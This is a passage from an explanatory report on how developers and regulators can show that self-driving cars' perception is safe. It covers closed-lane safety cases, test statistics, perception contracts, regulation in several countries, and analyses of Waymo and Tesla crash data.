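The 95% requirement allows a network to miss a sign in every frame, as well as in occasional frames. A network could meet it by detecting 95% of signs in every frame and never detecting the other 5%, so the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. Hawkins says engineers should work out how many detections per sign the car needs, and the formal requirement would be stronger if it included that number.

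Precision is also only a loose guide to how accurately a network places objects. With the camera from the earlier examples, a sign 60 centimetres wide is 15 pixels across at 80 metres. If the network draws a box 14 pixels across inside the true one, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.87, so the detection usually counts as correct. But if the car judges distance by the sign's size, it places the sign at 86 metres, almost 6 metres too far away. Hawkins asks developers to check that a box with too little overlap also breaks the distance limit. The safety argument also requires that any box that breaks the distance limit fails the overlap test.

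### A safety case for closed lanes

The same approach works for the claim "On freeways within its operational design domain, the car does not enter a closed lane." Waymo's cars failed to meet this claim in 2026. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much evidence such a claim needs.

No evidence can prove that a car will never enter a closure, so the developer first chooses an acceptance criterion, for instance no more than one entry per 100,000 closures that the cars pass. If the fleet passes a million closures a year and one entry in 50 injures someone, this criterion allows ten entries a year and, on average, one injury every five years. The developer can't derive the criterion from engineering alone, because it depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

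A car might enter a closed lane because it misses the closure or because it detects the closure and drives in anyway. Waymo's June filing mentioned both. The developer therefore divides the permitted risk between them:

| Claim | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Perception reports the closure in time | Misses no more than 1 closure in 20,000 |
| A run-time monitor catches closures that perception misses | Catches at least 90% of them |
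| Planning keeps out of a lane that perception reports as closed, even if another hazard is competing for attention | Fails at no more than 1 closure in 200,000 |

Perception and the monitor together fail at 1 closure in 200,000, and planning fails at another 1 in 200,000, so the total is the permitted 1 in 100,000.

"In time" needs a distance. At 65 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly at 4 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. Position needs a limit too. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side, so an error of half a metre in the line of cones would still leave a small gap. The perception requirement then becomes:

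*For at least 19,999 of every 20,000 closures, the system reports the lane as closed 120 metres before the car would cross the line of cones, places that line within 0.5 metres sideways, and keeps the lane closed until the car has passed.*

To meet this requirement, the cameras and lidars must stay aligned to better than 0.24 degrees, the angle that half a metre spans at 120 metres. At that distance, a cone 70 centimetres tall is only 12 pixels high in the camera image, so the requirement also sets a minimum for the camera's resolution.

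### Data, tests and the doubt that remains

Hawkins judges data by whether it matches the car's sensors and roads, is labelled accurately, has enough examples of rare classes, and covers all relevant conditions. Complete coverage is hard to achieve. In his own example, the levels of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage make 1,728 combinations. Even one image of each of the 43 classes of sign in every combination would take more than 74,000 images, but the example has only about 52,000. Some combinations hardly ever occur, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, such as ones of heavy rain.

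For closed lanes, the developer might vary the type of barrier, the lighting, the weather, the state of the old lane markings and how much traffic blocks the view. With four values each, these five factors give 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of values from different factors, such as plastic drums in rain, but they leave out at least three-quarters of the three-value combinations, such as drums in rain at night.

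People who did not help develop the network should assemble the final test set, as Hawkins recommends. To show with 95% confidence that perception misses no more than 1 closure in 20,000, the system has to detect about 60,000 independent closures without a miss. If it misses one, it needs about 95,000 in total. Ten recordings of the same roadworks don't count as ten closures, so few developers could collect this many on real roads. Simulation can supply the rest, but only if the developer shows that simulated cones are as hard to detect as real ones.

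The monitor is harder to test because it has to catch the closures that perception misses, which are rare by design. If it catches 29 missed closures out of 29, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90%. But if perception misses one closure in 20,000, collecting 29 real misses would take 580,000 closures. The developer can instead test the monitor on closures that older software missed, assuming that the new software's misses will be similar. Perception and the monitor can also fail for the same reason. If dirt on a sensor housing disables both in a fifth of the misses, they fail together at 1 closure in 100,000, which uses up the whole permitted risk and leaves none for planning errors.

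Tests also show where the claim stops being true. Hawkins's chosen network meets the precision requirement until the haze in the test images reaches 0.5 on the researchers' scale. The developer would have to find out how thick real fog is at that level, exclude thicker fog from the operational design domain, and give the car a way to detect thicker fog.

Assurance engineers call a reason why a claim may be false despite the evidence a defeater. A good safety case lists its defeaters openly:

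- Police may close a road with moving cars and no cones, as they did on Interstate 280.
- A crew may space its cones further apart than in any test, or the wind may knock some over.
- A later software release may change how planning ranks a closed lane against other hazards.

A developer must also revise its safety case after release. Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. With a limit of one incident per 100,000 closures, eight would be expected only if the cars had passed 800,000 closures in those five weeks. A developer with this safety case would have had to withdraw its claim well before the eighth incident.

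### Perception contracts: proving safety from a bounded error

Developers can use statistics to measure how often perception fails. They can also use a perception contract to try to prove that the car stays safe as long as perception errors stay within a known limit. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) traces the idea of perception contracts to work on safe simplified models of machine-learned perception.

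Let x be the true state of the car, such as its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane, and let e be the environment, such as the weather. The perception system h then outputs an estimate h(x, e). The contract M gives, for each true state, the full set of estimates that the system might output. R is a set of safe states in which the controller can always keep the car if perception is perfect. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set two conditions:

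- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every environment considered, h(x, e) lies within M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state is still in R.

If both hold and the car starts in R, it stays in R. The proof depends only on the size of the network's errors, not on how the network works.

On the road, only the estimate is available, not the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to work backwards from the estimate. They find all the true states that could have produced it, then control the car as if the riskiest of them were true. For example, suppose the estimated distance is always within 10% of the true one. If the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is 44 metres, the true distance is between 40 and 49 metres, so the controller brakes as if it were 40.

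Miao and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Their 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. To learn the set of possible true states, they trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states from three hours of simulated driving.

| | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
| --- | --- |
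| Perfect perception | 54 |
| Learned perception, uncorrected | 9 |
| Learned perception with correction | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, or 73%. In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe merely by driving very slowly. The researchers deliberately chose five kinds of bad weather in which perception failed, so the 73% does not estimate how many real crashes the method would prevent.

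The other 12 scenarios failed because the learned set did not always contain the true state. It did so 91.2% of the time on test data, but the proof requires 100%. The results also depended on the controller. With the same perception software, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe under one steering method, but made only six scenarios safe under another.

The proof also assumes that the controller is safe with perfect perception and that experts have listed the environmental conditions that matter. Missed objects are another problem. If heavy fog can make the camera miss a car 40 metres ahead, "nothing detected" could mean an empty road or a car at 40 metres. To keep the guarantee, the controller would have to drive as if a car were there whenever the camera detected nothing. A contract can handle this in fog by making the automated car slow down, but in clear weather it is useful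 only if the developer can show that perception never completely misses objects at short range.

### The United States and California: certify first, investigate later

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve models before they go on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and none tests whether an automated car can recognise a closed lane. In a research project, NHTSA examined 81 of the standards to determine how they could apply to new designs, such as cars without a steering wheel.

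NHTSA's main power is over defects. It can demand records, as it did from Tesla, and can order a safety recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, though companies usually file a recall before NHTSA orders one. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid known defects, but NHTSA often learns of a perception failure only after cars are involved in incidents on public roads. Much of the evidence of these failures comes from its crash-reporting programme, which NHTSA asked in 2026 for approval to continue for three more years.

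NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. But the guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

California requires more before a company can offer a driverless service. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. For cars, according to Automotive Fleet, it must complete at least 50,000 miles at each phase and provide a structured safety case for the hardware, software and operations. The minimum for heavy vehicles, which California had excluded until then, is 500,000 miles.

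Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence about rare errors. If a car has no serious failures in 50,000 miles, the developer can be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so. Cruise estimated that the fault that led its car to drag a pedestrian would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

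The DMV can also restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company" but that keeping score may be enough to motivate one. Robotaxi companies need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission too, and its requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

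### Approval before sale: Europe, the UN, Britain and China

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules in place since 2022 require performance tests and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users. The authority also checks whether the manufacturer's simulation tools are credible and reviews its safety management system, which is how the company finds, records and fixes risks.

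The new UN rules extend this approach to more countries through two documents with almost the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Both cover Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so they do not apply to a supervised system such as Tesla's.

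Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer must support its safety case with simulation, track tests and real driving, and its duties extend to suppliers and software developers, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An authority can also demand audits or further tests.

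The UN forum voted for Regulation 185 in June 2026, but the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation has existed since June, but it applies in a country only after that country has put it through its own rule-making. NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft and on how it might relate to future US action.

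Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Most of the system depends on further regulations, and the government aims to have it fully operating in the second half of 2027.

China approves vehicles model by model. In December 2025 its industry ministry issued the first permits for Level 3 cars, limited to certain roads. China told a UN working group in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Those provisions could include more fixed tests, which are easier to check than a written argument but also easier for a developer to train for.

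| Place | Who checks first | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The manufacturer | Self-certification and defect powers; new guidance voluntary and unfinished |
| California | DMV, and the utilities commission for robotaxis | New rules adopted in April; emergency-response duties in force since 1 July |
| European Union | National approval authority | Rules for fully automated vehicles in force since 2022 |
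| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority in a member country | Not in force |
| Britain | Government, under the 2024 Act | Full authorisation system not yet running |
| China | Industry ministry | Limited Level 3 permits; national rule builds on the UN draft |

### Can a developer be trusted to write its own case?

A company that wants to sell a car has a strong incentive to find its own safety argument convincing, and an aviation accident shows why that is dangerous. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for it, with an outside firm as independent adviser. In a 2009 review for the government, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

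Supporters of safety cases reply that only the developer knows the system well enough to write the argument, and that an outsider can still challenge it. That works if the outsider can see the raw test results and block a release. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but no US federal rule requires companies to follow it. The EU and UN rules let a public authority refuse approval, although it may have far fewer perception engineers than the company.

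Critics also object that outsiders can't see the thresholds. Waymo has published the twelve criteria it weighs before a release, but not the thresholds at which it would hold one back. Developers can reply that a single public number would suit one design and not another, and might encourage companies to optimise for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes similarly flexible draft UN guidance, in which manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a competent and careful driver, and no method counts as better than the others.

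Flexibility about methods is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping results secret. A developer could keep its software private and still publish its limit for closed-lane entries and the number of closures its cars have passed. Outsiders need both figures to tell whether eight incidents exceeded the rate the company had judged acceptable.

A deeper objection is that a network has no full specification. Engineers can state exactly when a brake should engage, but nobody can define every image that shows a closed lane. Miao and colleagues make the same point about perception networks in general, which have no stated error limits. The usual reply is to specify the result instead, as in the closed-lane requirement above, and accept statistical evidence that the network achieves it, though this works only for conditions that resemble the tests.

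That reply is weaker for end-to-end systems, because a network that turns images directly into steering may never output "lane closed". A developer can still count how often the car enters closed lanes, but can't test the system's perception separately or write a perception contract for it. In October 2026 Japan proposed reviewing the UN rules for such systems, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce after an accident. Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 also lack matching instructions for how an authority should assess them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both countries' papers.

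The Netherlands suggests auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, training and software changes, so that authorities don't have to approve a model again after every update. This would save them a lot of work, since developers update their networks often. But Waymo's school-bus fault came with a routine software release, and an audit of the company's procedures would have caught it only if those procedures included a test of whether the car stays stopped after stopping for the bus.

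## What does the crash record say about perception?

After release, outsiders can check a developer's safety argument against its cars' crashes. Waymo's driverless cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do on streets in the same cities, and independent researchers have also found large reductions. But a crash rate measures the whole driving system on the roads its operator chose, so a perception error can recur without changing the rate much.

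### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers published their first peer-reviewed comparisons with human benchmarks when the fleet was small. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) covered 7.14 million driverless miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or only three crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types.

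The newest figures come from Waymo's safety data page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance. The 95% intervals include uncertainty in Waymo's crash counts but not in the human figures.

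| Crashes with an injury | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

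The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashes with the crash rate would make the fleet look worse than it is.

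Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes road safety today, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

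### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76%.

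Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less in Los Angeles and 35% less in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap between the two San Francisco figures may arise partly because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and partly because Waymo gives extra weight to the districts it uses most.

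*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. The study found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

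*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) takes another approach, which needs no mileage data and so can include every company. It compares the mix of crash types in federal reports on driverless cars with the mix in police reports on human drivers, using a language model to sort the written descriptions. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it, compared with a ratio of one to one for human drivers.

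These two crash types come closest to a test of perception. A car that often misjudged the distance to traffic ahead, or missed fixed objects, should have more of these crashes. The low numbers suggest that serious errors of this kind are rare on the streets where these cars drive, or that the rest of the system usually compensates for them.

Jang also found that injury figures are biased because about half of the driverless cars in the crashes were empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between the shares of driverless and human crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off, in its own car or another vehicle, also fell by 82%, and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. This is good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's lower crash rate.

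None of this establishes a crash rate for the whole industry. IIHS points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. That would make driving with the system eight times safer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the Tesla figure is based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles. With that many collisions, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

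The dispute is about what Tesla compares. In a letter to NHTSA, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey (2026)) drew on a Reuters investigation to raise four objections:

- Tesla counted crashes with airbag deployments in its own cars but crashes in which a vehicle was towed away for everyone else. Many tow-away crashes are less severe.
- The average US car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.
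- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds of it, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called an earlier version of the report "marketing puffery".

Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports the company's application for European approval, makes a better comparison, between FSD and people driving Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road. This comparison largely answers the objection about older cars. Separating the results by type of road also matters, because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles people drove manually in these Teslas.

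But Tesla says it can't control for weather, traffic, time of day or how difficult the driving was, and that these may influence when drivers turn the system on. The effect could be large. Suppose that a tenth of all driving takes place in conditions ten times as dangerous as the rest, and that FSD users always switch to manual there. If FSD and manual driving were equally safe in the same conditions, manual driving by people without FSD would have a relative crash rate of

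0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

and FSD would have a rate of 1. The system would look 47% safer without preventing a single crash. These numbers are invented, but they produce an apparent benefit within Tesla's range.

Tesla's figures also measure the driver and the system together, and Tesla presents driver monitoring and human takeovers as part of its safety design. If FSD heads for the wrong lane and the driver corrects it, no collision occurs. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with FSD. That may reflect smoother driving, but emergency braking relies on the same cameras, so an obstacle they miss may not trigger braking.

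### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated error

Suppose a fleet enters a wrong or closed lane once every 200,000 miles, and one entry in 500 injures someone. The fault would then cause 0.01 injury crashes per million miles. That would raise Waymo's present rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, a change far too small to detect. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have entered a wrong or closed lane about 1,360 times, and those entries would have caused two or three injury crashes.

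Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes on ordinary streets. Its published comparison leaves out freeways, so the figure doesn't reflect the incidents in 2026 when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the California DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways, which doesn't contradict Waymo's claim because the two cover different roads.

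### The rule of three

If a type of event has never happened, its rate could still be above zero. Suppose that events occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in N miles is

e^(−rN)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so by the rule of three, the upper limit on their rate there is 3 / 67.1, or 0.045 per million miles. The human rate is 0.15 per million miles, so the record supports a reduction of at least 70%. Waymo also had no such crashes in Atlanta, which its page shows as a 100% reduction. But its cars drove 8.6 million miles there, so the upper limit is 0.35 per million miles, higher than the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record on its own is too short to show that Waymo is better than human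 drivers at avoiding serious injuries.

Deaths require much more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse than 1.09, near the bottom of that range, it would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Showing that it is ten times safer would take 2.75 billion.

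Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving them in San Francisco and Arizona, and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. With two events, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, so the upper limit is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is about twice the human figure, but the comparison is rough because the human figure counts people killed and includes freeways. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately.

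### How many miles show that a fix worked?

The same method applies to a software fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet entered closed lanes once per million freeway miles before an update. To claim a tenfold reduction, the developer has to show that the new rate is below one per 10 million miles, which takes 30 million miles with no repeats or about 47 million with one.

In practice the developer also has to estimate the old rate from a limited number of events. If the cars had k events in A miles before the fix and none in B miles after it, an exactly tenfold reduction would make the later miles as risky as B/10 of the earlier ones. The chance that all k events would fall before the fix is then

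(A / (A + B/10))^k

The developer needs enough miles to push this below 5%.

| Events before the fix | Miles before the fix | Miles needed without a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 million | 190 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 51 million |
| 13 | 13 million | 34 million |

Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes 13 times before its June update, which is enough to estimate fairly well how often the fault occurred before the change. If a fault has appeared only once, crash-free driving can hardly prove that a fix worked, so the developer has to rely on replays and staged tests.

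Good fixes can also fail this test. If an update reduced the rate exactly tenfold, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without a repeat. Even a hundredfold reduction would raise that chance only to 74%.

Errors at closed lanes are better measured per closure passed than per mile, because cars that the operator keeps away from known roadworks may drive 30 million miles and pass very few closures.

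### Why a new release or a new city weakens the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases. The company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that studies of other safety technologies also pool different versions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the past effect of the service, but the result is less informative about the software now in the cars.

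Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week, so a release that has been in every car for six weeks has driven about 23 million. Even if it has caused no serious injuries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.13 per million miles, only 38% below the human rate. Most of the software will be unchanged from earlier releases, so the miles they drove are also some evidence of its safety. But Waymo's system already had a good crash record when an update made its cars drive on past stopped school buses.

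Roads, weather and the human crash rate used for comparison differ from city to city. Waymo estimates that the rate of serious crashes among human drivers ranges from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco, and none of its five cities has much snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the vehicles are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

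### What US crash reports leave out

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is the only national source on crashes of driverless cars. It covers crashes in which the automation was active in the 30 seconds before the crash, and records details such as injuries, airbags, towing, and how the vehicles were moving. It doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size.

The records also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA in a comment that it had excluded 25% of unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. Of the rest, 78% were too minor for a person to have reported to the police. Towing is a poor guide to severity, because operators have cars towed when they can't resume driving by themselves. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

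Changes in crash-reporting rules can look like changes in safety. Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of that drop may be real, but in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes.

To judge whether the car misread the road, readers have to rely mainly on the operator's written description. These descriptions can be incomplete. In at least 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the description didn't mention it. Descriptions can also favour the operator's car. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model identified it as the striking car from the text in only seven. Companies can also redact the description, and the senators say that Tesla regularly does. IIHS has asked NHTSA to stop companies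 from redacting whole descriptions and to require them to report monthly mileage for each location.

The order covers only crashes, which is its largest gap as a record of perception errors. If a car drives down an empty oncoming lane or passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the event doesn't have to be reported. The public learned of many such events from passengers, police, school-bus cameras and safety recalls, so which cases are known depends partly on whether someone was there to see them. The senators want NHTSA to require reports of traffic violations, sudden stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and incidents involving school buses, pedestrians and cyclists, even without a crash. NHTSA has described the current system as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies' safety.
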